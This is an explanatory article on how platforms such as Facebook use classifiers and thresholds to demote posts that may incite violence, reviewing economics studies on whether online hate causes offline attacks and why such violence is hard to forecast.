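# Using platform classifiers to demote posts that may provoke offline violence

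## How a platform lowers a post's rank with a classifier

Social media platforms choose which posts each user sees and in what order. *Demotion* means lowering a post's place in that order so that fewer people see it, whereas *removal* means taking the post off the platform. Platforms demote clickbait, near-nudity and many other kinds of material, and some also demote posts that may provoke violence offline. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a rule category for such posts called *violence and incitement*, which covers threats, calls for violence and help in carrying it out. No staff could read every post in time, so Meta relies on a *classifier*, a machine-learning model that gives each post a *score* between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to a defined category.

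Most of the public documentation concerns Meta, especially Facebook's Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the app. Other companies' systems differ, sometimes in important ways.

### From upload to feed

Suppose someone has been murdered in a small town. A member of the town's Facebook group writes that everybody knows where the suspect's brother lives and that people should go there tonight. The post contains no explicit threat, and the writer may want either a protest or a beating.

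When another member of the group opens Facebook, the system gathers the posts it could show her. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, by three Facebook managers (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), puts this inventory at more than a thousand posts per person. It includes everything her friends, groups and followed Pages have shared since her last visit, plus recent posts she missed. A post she has already seen can also return if her friends have since discussed it, so posts that people argue about can be shown to her again.

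Next come the predictions. Meta runs more than 100 models in Feed, most of which estimate how likely this particular user is to do something with this particular post: comment on it, share it, linger over it, hide it. The system then combines the estimates into a *relevance score* and sorts the posts by it. Meta describes the ingredients and leaves out the formula, but a weighted sum conveys the idea:

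R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the value the company puts on that action. Some weights are negative because Meta uses predicted reports, hides and angry reactions to push a post down. In an invented example, the weights are 10 for a comment, 20 for a share and −50 for a report. If the group member has a 10% chance of commenting on the post about the brother, a 4% chance of sharing it and a 1% chance of reporting it, then R = 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. A cousin's holiday photo, with a 5% chance of a comment, a 2% chance of a share and no chance of a report, scores 0.9, so it appears below the post about the brother.

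The classifier estimates whether the post breaks a rule, regardless of who sees it, and the platform turns that estimate into a penalty. If the penalty halves the relevance score, the post about the brother drops from 1.3 to 0.65 and ranks below the photo. Most people have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session, so they may not see a post that falls far enough.

Meta's descriptions differ slightly on where in the sequence this happens. Lada and colleagues put the "integrity processes", Facebook's name for its checks on problematic posts, before a lightweight model that cuts the inventory to about 500 posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, mentions the cut first and the integrity processes after it. The order could matter because a penalty applied before the cut might keep a post out of the 500, while a later one could only move it down among them.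 Both accounts are simplified, and Meta says it deliberately discloses less about the signals it uses to find problematic posts, to avoid helping people game them. After the main scoring, a last pass adjusts for variety so that the user does not get several videos in a row.

All this applies to posts from people, groups and Pages the user is already connected to. Feed also recommends posts from strangers. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the company excludes any of these posts that go against its Recommendation Guidelines, a separate set of rules for what it will suggest. A post can therefore be ineligible for recommendation and still reach the author's friends.

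### What can happen to the post

The platform acts when the classifier's score passes a *threshold*, and it can set different thresholds for different actions. To use invented figures again, if the post about the brother scores 0.2, the platform will probably leave it alone. At 0.7 it might demote the post, send it to a human reviewer, or do both. At 0.98 it might remove the post without human review. How much a company automates these decisions depends on the type of content. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said on a press call that automated systems removed clear cases such as spam and nudity, but generally passed hate speech and bullying to reviewers because those judgements needed more nuance (Facebook, 2018). A veiled call to violence looks more like hate speech or bullying.

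Two easily confused kinds of post qualify for demotion. *Likely violating content* is posts that a classifier predicts break a rule but that no reviewer has confirmed. Meta's guideline for these posts, *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards*, provides for their removal as soon as anyone confirms the violation. *Borderline content* comes close to breaking a rule but doesn't, so a reviewer would leave it up. The post about the brother could be either. It breaks the rule if the writer meant a beating, even though the platform is unsure, but it is borderline at most if the writer meant an angry but peaceful crowd.

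The size of the penalty also varies. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* lists the confidence of the company's systems and the poster's past violations as factors. Meta also reserves the right to adjust enforcement temporarily in one region or during a critical event. A temporary tightening of thresholds, penalties or sharing limits when violence threatens is a *crisis measure*. A platform can also slow the spread of posts without a violence classifier by using a *content-neutral limit*, which applies regardless of what a post says. For example, it can demote anything that has passed through a long chain of reshares.

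### Counting the mistakes

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 posts, 100 really are violence and incitement, and a classifier flags 200 of the 100,000. Posts in this category are normally rare.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other posts | 120 | 99,780 | 99,900 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of posts that belong to the category, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. *Recall* is the share of those posts that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that belong to the category, here 80 of 200, or 40%. If the platform demotes every flagged post, the other 120 are *wrong demotions*, also called false positives.

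The classifier in the table wrongly flags only about one harmless post in 800, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Raising the threshold would usually improve precision and lower recall. Whether to favor precision or recall depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. Few people would accept removal at 40% precision, but a mild demotion at that level is at least arguable, which is much of why demotion appeals to companies with imperfect classifiers.

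Prevalence can also mean the share of *views* that go to posts in the category. Demotion lowers this share but doesn't change the share of posts that are in the category.

A classifier is *well calibrated* if, among posts with a score of 0.7, about 70% belong to the category. Without calibration, a threshold of 0.7 is a cut-off on an arbitrary scale, and the platform has to check samples by hand to find out what share of the posts above it belong to the category.

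### Why demote at all

In May 2020, Zuckerberg explained why Facebook had left up a post by President Trump about protests in Minnesota. He said that Facebook should remove a post that incites violence, even if a politician wrote it. Under this policy, confirmed incitement should be removed rather than demoted. The case for demotion therefore rests on posts that the company cannot confirm as incitement, or has not yet confirmed.

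Review takes time, and reviewers can check only a small fraction of what is posted. In 2018 Facebook's reviewers handled more than two million pieces of content a day, according to Zuckerberg's November 2018 note *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (reproduced in Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020). Lada and colleagues later counted the platform's inventory in the trillions. Depending on the type of content, reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Zuckerberg conceded that even an error rate of one in a hundred would leave a very large number of mistakes, which at two million decisions a day would be 20,000 daily. Demotion lets the platform act on a suspicion before review is complete, and it harms the author less than removal would if the suspicion is wrong.

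Zuckerberg wrote in his note that Facebook's research suggested people engage more with a post, on average, as it gets closer to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement will then favour posts just inside the limit, and people who want an audience will learn to write them. Moving the limit does not help, because the same pattern appears at the new one. His remedy was to reduce a post's distribution as it nears the limit, so that being provocative no longer brings a larger audience.

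The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence that it applies to posts that may provoke violence. The note reports the finding as the company's own and illustrates it with a sketched curve. Its examples are revealing photographs and offensive posts that don't meet the definition of hate speech, and its stated priority was clickbait and misinformation. Zuckerberg said that the pattern held for almost every category of content, but he did not show that it holds for veiled threats, which might just as easily frighten readers away. The argument about incentives also requires people to notice that their reach has dropped and to write differently, and someone calling a crowd to a house tonight is unlikely to be thinking about next month's audience. The useful part of the argument for that post is that, without a penalty, the ranking system may show it to more people because of the comments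 it provokes.

Meta still describes its approach in *Taking action* as remove, reduce and inform. "Reduce" means demoting posts, and "inform" covers warnings and added context.

### How Meta's guidelines have changed

On 23 September 2021, Facebook published a list of what it demoted, years after it had begun demoting posts. *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (Stepanov, 2021) gathered rules that had been scattered across the company's announcements. Stepanov, a product director, grouped the reasons for demotion under users' feedback, incentives for publishers and the safety of the community. Some of the guidelines applied worldwide and others only in certain places.

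The first update to Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, in December 2021, added demotions of likely violating content for "violence and incitement, bullying and harassment, and spam from public groups", according to the change log. (It is unclear whether "from public groups" applies to all three or only to spam.) The same update added hostile speech to the borderline guideline and dropped conspiracy networks that induce violence from it, because Meta had begun to remove that material.

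In October 2023 Meta withdrew the borderline guideline and said that it now took a personalised approach. The system makes borderline hate speech or gory images less visible to people who prefer not to see them. This is a sensible way to handle content that people find distasteful, but it is poorly suited to incitement, because incitement endangers people other than the reader, and the readers most likely to join a violent crowd may not want to see less of it.

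Meta made its largest cut to the guidelines in July 2025, when it removed fourteen. Six months earlier, it had declared that its approach to moderation had "gone too far", in a statement that Masnick's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta's New Content Moderation* quotes at length. Most of the removed guidelines dealt with spam and low quality, but two bear on violence. One covered posts that indicate suspicious virality. Judging by its title, it concerned how a post spreads and would have worked much like a content-neutral limit. The other covered posts by repeat violators. Past violations may still count, because *Types of Content We Demote*, which Meta updated on the same day, still lists them as a factor in the size of a demotion.

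Meta kept "likely violating content" on its list of demotions, and in March 2026 the category still included violence and incitement. On 25 August 2026, the change log had no entry later than July 2025. This is decent evidence that the demotion remains in use, but not proof. In October 2024, Meta corrected the log to say that it had not used its demotion for fake accounts since 2022, so at least one entry had described a discontinued practice for about two years.

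### What X, TikTok and YouTube disclose

X, formerly Twitter, comes closest to Meta's practice. According to X's *Our range of enforcement options*, the company may drop a post from search and from the For You and Following timelines, rank it lower among replies, or confine it to the author's profile. Since April 2023 it has labeled such posts, and users can appeal. The labels at first applied only to hateful conduct, but X's *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024 records that X extended them to violent content. X describes these restrictions as a penalty for posts that *violate* its rules, whereas Meta demotes posts based on a prediction. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, since X told Singapore's regulator that it enforces its rules with both machine learning and human review, and a machine's finding of a violation is also a prediction. PPC Land's *X's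 algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X published its feed code on 20 January 2026, with a ranking model adapted from the language model Grok-1.

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes an automated check of videos at upload, before anyone sees them. The system removes videos it identifies as violations with high confidence and sends doubtful ones to moderators. Videos that gather many views may go to moderators again. The closest measure to demotion is making a video ineligible for the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommendations, a decision that can be appealed. The report's list of ineligible material includes hate speech and graphic content but has no entry for violent and criminal behaviour. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, preserves the rules in force from September 2025, which forbid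 threats and encouragement of violence outright. TikTok therefore seems to handle incitement mainly by removing it. In August 2026, a notice on TikTok's *Community Guidelines* (2026) announced that a new version would replace those rules on 24 September.

YouTube says the least about violence. In January 2019 it announced that it would begin to recommend borderline videos less, and it later reported that US watch time from these recommendations, excluding channels viewers subscribed to, fell by 70% that year. By March 2021 the change had reached every market. The 70% figure is YouTube's own and covers borderline content as a whole. Outside evaluators also rate videos, and their ratings help train the systems, according to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*. But YouTube tells them to judge expertise, reputation and whether a video delivers what it promises, which are better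 criteria for assessing false medical claims than threats. In June 2026 YouTube's *Recommendations*, its public explanation of the system, covered channel quality and the evaluators but did not mention borderline content.

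## Checking whether online speech leads to offline violence

Demoting the post about the suspect's brother protects him only if showing it to fewer people makes an attack less likely. It may not, because the people willing to beat him might hear about the gathering from a cousin, or the thread might only reflect anger that would have led to violence anyway.

A correlation between online posts and attacks does not show that the posts caused the attacks. More than a million refugees came to Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them became frequent. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, counted the posts containing the word for "refugee" on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. That weekly count explains about 34% of the week-to-week variation in attacks, and places where at least one user of the page lived were three times as likely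 as others to have had an attack. But a large town will usually have more AfD users and more attacks than a village, even if the users have nothing to do with the attacks.

Offline events can also trigger online hate. AfD followers' tweets about refugees became markedly more hostile in early 2019, which Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, attribute to the trial of a refugee for the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl. Such a crime can provoke posts and attacks independently, and attacks can provoke more posts. Fortune (2018), covering an early version of the German study, noted the economists' warning that part of their correlation might come from Facebook users reacting to violence.

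### What happened when Facebook went down

To get closer to cause and effect, Müller and Schwarz first compared towns with each other. Two German non-profits had recorded 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. Two thirds were damage to refugees' homes, and there were also 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. The economists sorted the incidents by week and municipality, and used public profiles to work out where almost 40,000 people active on the AfD page lived. They then estimated an equation which, without its control variables, looks like this:

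A = β × U × P + town + week

A is the number of attacks per refugee in one town in one week. U is the number of AfD page users per inhabitant, and P is the number of posts about refugees on the page nationwide that week. The town term controls for anything permanent about a place, such as an old neo-Nazi scene, and the week term controls for anything that affects all of Germany at once. β then measures whether attacks rise more in towns with many AfD page users when the page has many posts about refugees.

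Bochum and Hannover differ by about one standard deviation in U. Between a quiet week (one standard deviation below the average number of posts) and a heated one (one above), attacks rise more in the city with more users, and the extra rise is about 35% of the average rate. This is small in absolute terms, because the average municipality had about 0.007 attacks a week, and 35% more would be about 0.009.

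Support for the AfD doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Once the equation includes the party's Facebook users, towns with more AfD voters show no significant extra rise in attacks on refugees in heated weeks. Posts on the same page about Muslims, Jews or the European Union don't predict these attacks either. Still, towns with many AfD Facebook users might be volatile for some unmeasured reason.

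Outages help with that problem. When Facebook fails, the town, its residents' opinions and the news all stay as they were, but for a while people cannot read the page. The attack rates in this table are invented:

| | Quiet week | Heated week | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook working, many AfD users | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Facebook working, few AfD users | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Facebook down, many AfD users | 2 | 3 | 1 |
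| Facebook down, few AfD users | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When Facebook is working, attacks rise by 2 more in the town with many users than in the other town, but when Facebook is down, they rise equally in both. If the page only reflected local hatred, the gap would remain during the outage, because the hatred would still be there. If attacks caused the posts rather than the reverse, an outage would reduce the posts but not the attacks.

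The real data show something similar. In the 2019 draft, β is 0.398 in ordinary weeks and falls by 0.327 in the eight weeks with a major Facebook failure, so about four fifths of the gap disappears. With more control variables, the whole gap disappears. Eight weeks is a very small sample, though, and the draft treats the whole week as affected however long the failure lasted. As a check, the economists drew eight other weeks at random, treated them as outage weeks, and repeated this 500 times. The real outages produced a stronger result than 95% of the draws, which barely passes the usual test for statistical significance.

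Local internet failures are more numerous and affect only some towns in a given week. Müller and Schwarz count 313 severe cases, each a municipality in a particular week. Local posting on the AfD page dropped in those weeks, so people apparently did not just switch to their phones. Attacks were about 70% lower than average, and the link between refugee posts and attacks disappeared. But an internet failure cuts people off from much more than Facebook, and might keep would-be attackers at home trying to get it fixed. Müller and Schwarz respond that if losing the internet in general were responsible, the drop in attacks should have been larger in places with more broadband, and it was not.

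A bigger difficulty is that attacks are rare. At the average rate, 313 municipality-weeks would contain about two attacks, so the 70% drop amounts to one or two fewer attacks. A looser definition of an outage, covering more than 1,200 municipality-weeks, gives similar results, but even that sample would contain only about eight attacks at the average rate. The estimated effect is also too large. An outage should reduce β to roughly zero, but here β falls from 0.369 to about −1.7, as if hostile posts had begun to protect refugees in the towns with the most AfD users. Müller and Schwarz suggest that the effect is so large because an outage cuts users off completely. That could explain why the gap closes, but hardly why it reverses. It seems more likely that the gap reverses because a few attacks happened in unusual places.

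The design is good, but the data are thin. The Facebook outages and the internet outages have different weaknesses, yet their results point the same way, which lends the finding some support. The 2019 draft adds further support by showing that the link between posts and attacks weakened in weeks when Brexit, Donald Trump's election or the European football championship drew attention in Germany. When Müller and Schwarz (2021) published the study in an economics journal, they kept the outages as their test of causation. In the draft, they write that Facebook spreads hateful feelings that have other sources, and that they do not claim it creates attacks "out of thin air".

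### Nudging attackers or making more of them

Even if the outage results are right, they might reflect only the timing of attacks. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, point out that attackers could be choosing the days when hostile posts are most plentiful. For example, an arsonist who would have acted in March anyway might act in February instead. Online hate would then have caused the February attack, but removing it would only have delayed the fire until March.

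A study of Trump's tweets by the same two economists found that hate crimes against Muslims rose in US counties with many Twitter users, but only after Trump's presidential campaign began. If those counties had always been more hostile to Muslims, the difference should have appeared earlier. However, it is hard to separate the effect of the tweets from that of the rest of the campaign by timing alone. Bursztyn and colleagues take a similar view of this study as well. They think the pattern is consistent with tweets nudging some users into committing crimes without fundamentally changing their beliefs.

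Their own study covers a longer period and a different cause, the arrival of a whole platform, VKontakte (VK), which is Russia's equivalent of Facebook. Comparing cities with high and low VK use would be misleading, since young, growing cities might have more of both VK use and ethnic violence. The economists needed what statisticians call an *instrument*, a reason for some cities to have more VK use that had nothing to do with violence.

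The study relies on how VK first spread. Pavel Durov launched the network in October 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. The early users were mostly his fellow students, who drew in friends and relatives back home. A city that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore got a lasting head start in VK use. Cities that send many students there may be unusual in other ways, so the study controls for how many they sent in cohorts several years older and younger. In effect, it compares cities that sent students during Durov's years with cities that sent them earlier or later.

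The study uses hate crimes recorded between 2007 and 2015 by SOVA, a Russian non-governmental organisation. It finds that 10% more VK use led to 21.7% more hate crimes in the cities where Rodina, a nationalist party, had done best in the 2003 election. There was no effect where Rodina had minimal support. The increase was larger for crimes with several perpetrators, which fits the idea that VK helped people who already wanted to attack someone find each other.

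The increase probably doesn't come from VK making hate crimes easier to hear about and record, because that should have raised the count in other cities too, and it did not. A decade is also too long for VK to have only changed when the crimes happened, so the objection to the German study does not apply here. However, the study has no information about what people posted. It measures the presence of a whole social network, including its groups, private messages and holiday photographs, so it cannot show whether demoting particular posts would reduce violence.

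VK also seems to have changed people's attitudes. In 2018 the economists surveyed more than 4,000 people in 124 cities about whether they felt annoyance or dislike towards some ethnicities. Few people like to admit this, so the survey used a *list experiment*. One randomly chosen group saw a list of harmless statements and said only how many they agreed with. Another group did the same with a list that also included the hostile statement. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the hostile statement, although no individual has admitted it. By this measure, 10% more VK use raised the share of people who agreed by 9.5%. The effect disappeared when the survey asked the question directly, so VK had apparently made more people xenophobic and also more careful about saying so.

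### Germany's law on removing hateful posts

The studies so far examine what happens when a platform arrives or stops working. A company deciding how to treat hostile posts would learn more from knowing whether violence falls when a platform keeps running and moderates more. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, offers a way to test this. It became law in October 2017, and from January 2018 large platforms faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a user's report.

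Jiménez Durán and colleagues first checked whether the law changed what people saw. They collected tweets about refugees from 2016 to 2019 and scored them with Perspective, a Google classifier that rates how toxic a text is. Facebook did not allow a similar collection. After the law, the score fell by 19% of the average among users whose earlier tweets had been the most toxic, and by 5% among AfD followers.

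The smaller figure is more trustworthy. The study selected the most toxic users by their tweets over the whole period before the law. Some of them were only temporarily more toxic than usual, so their scores would have fallen towards the average even without the law. Because the selection period ended when the law began, this fall would start at the same time and look like an effect of the law. The AfD followers do not have this problem, since the study selected them by whom they followed. An earlier comparison of Twitter users in Germany and Austria, which Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite, found a drop of about 2.5% in the number of hateful tweets on migration and religion.

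To test for an effect on violence, the study again compares German municipalities by their number of AfD Facebook users, using quarterly counts of 10,080 incidents between 2016 and 2019. If online hate had been contributing to attacks and the law reduced that hate, attacks should have fallen most where the most people had been reading it. Before the law, attacks followed similar trends in towns with many and few AfD users. Afterward, they fell by a further 1% for each standard deviation of additional AfD users, and the difference lasted through the two years of data after the law.

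The 1% in the paper's abstract is probably too low, given the study's own estimate of −0.009. The economists measure attacks on the inverse hyperbolic sine scale, which works like a logarithm for large numbers, so that a change of 0.01 means about 1%. Near zero, however, it works like an ordinary count, and the average municipality had only about 0.14 incidents a quarter. The average before the law was 0.12 on the same scale, so a fall of 0.009 is 7 or 8%. The effect may therefore be several times larger than the abstract suggests, but the estimate still compares towns with each other and does not give the law's effect on Germany as a whole.

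Something else that happened at the same time may explain the fall in attacks. The obvious candidate is the federal election of September 2017, just before the law took effect. The study controls for how each town voted. After the law, attacks went up in towns with many AfD voters, relative to other towns, but went down in towns with many AfD Facebook users. If far-right feeling had cooled generally after the election, attacks would have fallen in both. The end of the AfD's online campaign might have affected only its Facebook audience, but then we would expect attacks in those towns to have climbed during the campaign, and the estimates for the quarters before the law are flat.

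To estimate the national effect, Jiménez Durán and colleagues built a *synthetic* Germany, a weighted mixture of 21 other countries whose hate crime figures had tracked Germany's before the law. From 2018 to 2020, the real Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic one. The economists repeated the analysis as if each of the other countries had passed the law instead, and few of the gaps were as striking (p = 0.045). Lithuania makes up 55% of the mixture, an odd match for a country of more than 80 million people, but the result holds without it. Homicides, which the law should not have affected, show no clear change. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of towns because it covers a single country, and the gap would also include the effects of any other German hate crime policy from those years.

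### How the law might have worked

A platform would want to know whether moderation prevented attacks by changing people's opinions or by making it harder to organise. Demoting the right post early could do a lot to prevent violence that night if moderation works mainly by disrupting organising, but little if it works mainly by changing opinions.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues favour the explanation that online speech leads to violence by helping people organise attacks, rather than by changing their attitudes. Their estimated effect is twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. In a large household survey, social media users did not become friendlier to refugees between 2016 and 2018, compared with non-users.

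Neither finding is strong. The economists could establish the number of attackers in only 9% of incidents. Among those, group attacks were already more common, so an effect twice as large in absolute terms may be no larger in proportion. The survey asked people directly whether refugees were good for the economy, the culture and so on, which is the kind of question that did not reveal the change in Russia. A law against hateful posts might well affect what people are willing to tell an interviewer as well as what they think. The Russian study better supports organising as a mechanism, but it also finds that opinions changed, and both could be true over different periods.

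Stricter moderation under the law did not drive users away from the affected platforms, as their number of users rose by about 8% compared with other websites and countries. Over the same years, Germany fell from third to seventeenth place in an expert index of freedom of expression. Jiménez Durán and colleagues do not know whether the law was responsible, and they warn against reading their results as "blanket support for content moderation".

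Müller and Schwarz, who co-wrote the earlier paper, are more forthright in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025). They state that hateful activity online affects what people do offline, and that the law disrupted the channels by which hatred becomes violence. The earlier paper supports the first claim reasonably well but the second less so, because it could establish little about those channels. Müller and Schwarz also suggest that language models could soften hateful posts, which might distort debate less than removing them.

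### Meta's slide on causation

On 17 November 2020, staff at Facebook (now Meta) discussed an exception in the company's violence and incitement rules that allowed some threats against people accused or convicted of crimes. In a slide on research findings, Facebook's *Policy Forum* (2020) said that incitement on social media and offline violence might be related, but that "research has not identified evidence of a causal linkage". It added that practical and ethical constraints limited rigorous research.

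Read narrowly, the sentence was correct, because nobody had isolated posts that incite violence and shown that they caused any. The German study counted posts that mention refugees. One post it quotes is vile, speculating about a plot to wipe out German genes, but it does not call for action. The Russian study did not look at posts.

However, the slide went beyond the narrow reading by adding that research *had* found causal links between media content more broadly and public behaviour, with protest movements as the example. Its sources included a 2020 article by Enikolopov and co-authors. Enikolopov was also a co-author of the paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, which took its instrument, Durov's fellow students, from that article and applied it to hate crimes. That paper had been available for eleven months by the time of the meeting. Müller and Schwarz (2017) had first posted their German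 study, which was about Facebook itself, almost three years before the meeting, and the press had since covered it.

The list of sources was marked as not exhaustive, so the staff may have known both papers and found them unconvincing. Doubt was reasonable, partly because there were few attacks in the outage weeks. But in that case the slide should have said that some researchers had found a causal link between social media and hate crime, and that the evidence was disputed. Someone deciding on the exception would have concluded that no such evidence existed. The remark about constraints on research was also misleading, because outages and student cohorts let economists study the question without deliberately exposing anyone to incitement.

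The sentence would be harder to defend today. The German study has appeared in a journal, and the study of NetzDG suggests that pressuring platforms to moderate content reduced attacks. The sentence still holds if read narrowly, because none of this work separates incitement from other hostile speech. Jiménez Durán and colleagues come closest. They find that Perspective's score for threats also fell after the law, but they do not show that the fall in threats led to the fall in attacks.

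### From towns and laws to one post

A company that demotes posts can't use the German figures to work out how much violence each demotion prevents. Twitter removed at least 50,000 tweets under NetzDG in 2018, and Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year. Dividing these figures gives one crime for every 200 tweets, but that ratio is meaningless because Twitter was only one of several platforms under the law, and Facebook was far larger in Germany. The law may also have influenced people whose posts nobody removed, because they grew afraid of prosecution or realised that others disapproved.

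Demotion may not deter users in the same way. NetzDG was a famous law with large fines, and users can usually tell when their post has been removed, but they may never find out that it was demoted. Jiménez Durán and colleagues mention that platforms might also have changed their algorithms to show Germans less hateful content, which would be much closer to demotion. They could not separate the effect of such a change from the effects of removals and deterrence.

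An outage also hides more than a demotion does. It hides the post about the brother, a neighbour's comment that the brother has done nothing wrong, and the message in which two friends agree to meet at the house. Demoting the post would leave the message untouched. It would also reduce the post's readership unevenly. Because Feed's ranking is personal, the members keenest on this kind of post may still see it near the top, while the mildly curious stop seeing it. If the keenest members are the dangerous ones, the demotion could remove most of the audience but little of the risk. If they need a crowd of onlookers to give them courage, it could reduce the risk considerably. A study that counts attacks by town and week cannot distinguish these cases.

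A platform could learn more by randomly exempting some posts from demotion. But this would deliberately leave suspected incitement at full reach, which is hard to justify, and the platform would still need enough violent incidents to measure an effect. Even at the height of the refugee crisis, when attacks were unusually frequent, all of Germany recorded about 30 incidents a week, most of them damage to buildings.

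## Trying to forecast violence from posts, accounts and places

Because violence is rare, its causes are hard to study and it is hard to forecast. A platform might want to forecast whether a post will provoke violence, whether an account's owner will attack someone, or whether a place is about to see unrest. Demotion seems to require a forecast about the post, which is the hardest of the three to make.

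### One post in ten million

Suppose a platform carries a billion posts a day, of which 100 will contribute to violence. Its classifier catches 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented and assume an unusually accurate classifier. It would flag 99 of the dangerous posts and about a million others, so only about one flagged post in 10,000 would contribute to violence.

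The same calculation works for any classifier. Let π be the prevalence, r the recall and f the *false positive rate*, meaning the share of posts outside the category that the classifier flags. Out of N posts, πN belong to the category, and the classifier flags rπN of them. It also flags f(1 − π)N of the others. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

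When the category is very rare and most flags are wrong, the probability that a flagged post contributes to violence is close to π × r/f. Here r/f is 990, so a flagged post is about 990 times as likely to contribute to violence as a post picked at random. Because the probability for a random post is one in ten million, the probability for a flagged post is still only about one in 10,000.

The hypothetical classifier described earlier had 40% precision and nearly the same false positive rate, but one post in a thousand belonged to its category, compared with one in ten million here.

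A lower false positive rate helps, but it has to be extremely low. If the platform still has a billion posts and recall is still 99%, precision changes as follows:

| False positive rate | Posts wrongly flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 50% |

Better language models should lower the rate, but probably not to one in ten million, because much of what determines whether a post leads to violence is not in the post. Whether anyone beats the suspect's brother depends on who reads the post, whether they have been drinking, and whether the police have parked outside his house. A classifier that uses only the text has to give identical posts in two towns the same score, even though they can have different results.

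Human review doesn't solve this, because reviewers can judge whether a post breaks a rule but can't predict what its readers will do. A million flags a day would also be about half of what Facebook's reviewers handled daily in 2018.

### No record of what a post led to

Classifiers learn from labelled examples. A reviewer can label a post as incitement just by reading it, but to label it as having contributed to violence, somebody must find out that an attack happened, identify the attackers and work out what they had read beforehand. Almost no posts are investigated this way. Police might learn that the brother's attackers met through the town's Facebook group, but they are unlikely to tell Meta which of forty comments mattered. If developers then treat all forty as harmless, the comments that did matter will be mislabelled in the training data.

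Researchers have mostly predicted things they can observe online. *Before the Outrage* (Ollagnier, 2025) reviews about 50 studies that try to forecast antisocial behaviour on social media, such as whether a civil thread will turn abusive, how far a hateful post will spread, or whether a banned user will reoffend. It sorts the work into five kinds of task, all of which forecast online behaviour. Even for these tasks, data are scarce and models go out of date as behaviour changes.

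Even a complete record of attacks would not show how much each post contributed. A dozen members may have written about the brother, after a week of rumours and a funeral. Together their posts may have brought out the crowd, though removing any one of them might have changed nothing. The platform's ranking is also a cause, because it affects how many people read each post.

Violence also changes form. A classifier trained on posts that preceded arson at refugee housing may be of little use when the next targets are election officials. Developers can retrain it once they have examples, but there are none when a new kind of violence begins.

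Successful demotions make it harder to tell which posts were dangerous. If the platform demotes the post about the brother and no attack follows, either the post was harmless or the demotion worked. Developers who label it harmless because no attack followed will train the next version of the classifier to leave similar posts alone. This mislabeling increases as demotions prevent more attacks.

### People who announce an attack

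A forecast about an account draws on more than one post. It can also draw on research in *threat assessment*, the practice of judging whether a particular person poses a risk of violence. Specialists call it *leakage* when someone tells a third party that they intend to harm a target.

Leakage, the disclosure of an intent to do harm before an attack, is common among attackers. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had disclosed an intent to do harm, including 12 of the 13 who attacked primary or secondary schools. More than half of the 79 had spoken only of violence in general.

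A platform would have seen little of this, because 52 of the 79 disclosed their intent in person and only ten did so online. The online figure is low partly because the data start long before social media. *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), a study of 173 attacks from 2016 to 2020 by the US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center, found that nearly a quarter of the attackers had made concerning statements online, a broader category that includes suicidal remarks and hateful posts as well as threats. Online disclosure may be becoming more common. CNA's *Fame Seeking Fixation and Leakage* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly want fame, and that those who do are more likely to reveal their plans explicitly, for instance by posting them. However, Peterson and colleagues found no link between fame-seeking and leakage in their older cases.

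An online disclosure can also come too late. The man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 used the social network Gab. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study of the warning signs, counts only his final post as leakage, and he published it about a minute before the attack.

Far more people make alarming statements than carry out attacks, so the finding does not show that people who announce violence are likely to commit it. Going by the Secret Service figures, about eight attackers a year had made concerning statements online. If 100,000 Americans a year make similar statements (an invented and probably low number), about one in 12,000 of them will carry out a mass attack. The National Threat Assessment Center cautions that most people who show the warning signs never attack, and that threat assessment is not designed to predict who will.

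Lesser violence is more common and therefore easier to forecast. *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 257 people who admitted to having made a threat, and 52% said they had later committed or attempted violence, ranging from shoving to homicide. The participants were paid volunteers from an online marketplace for small tasks, so this is not the rate for threats in general.

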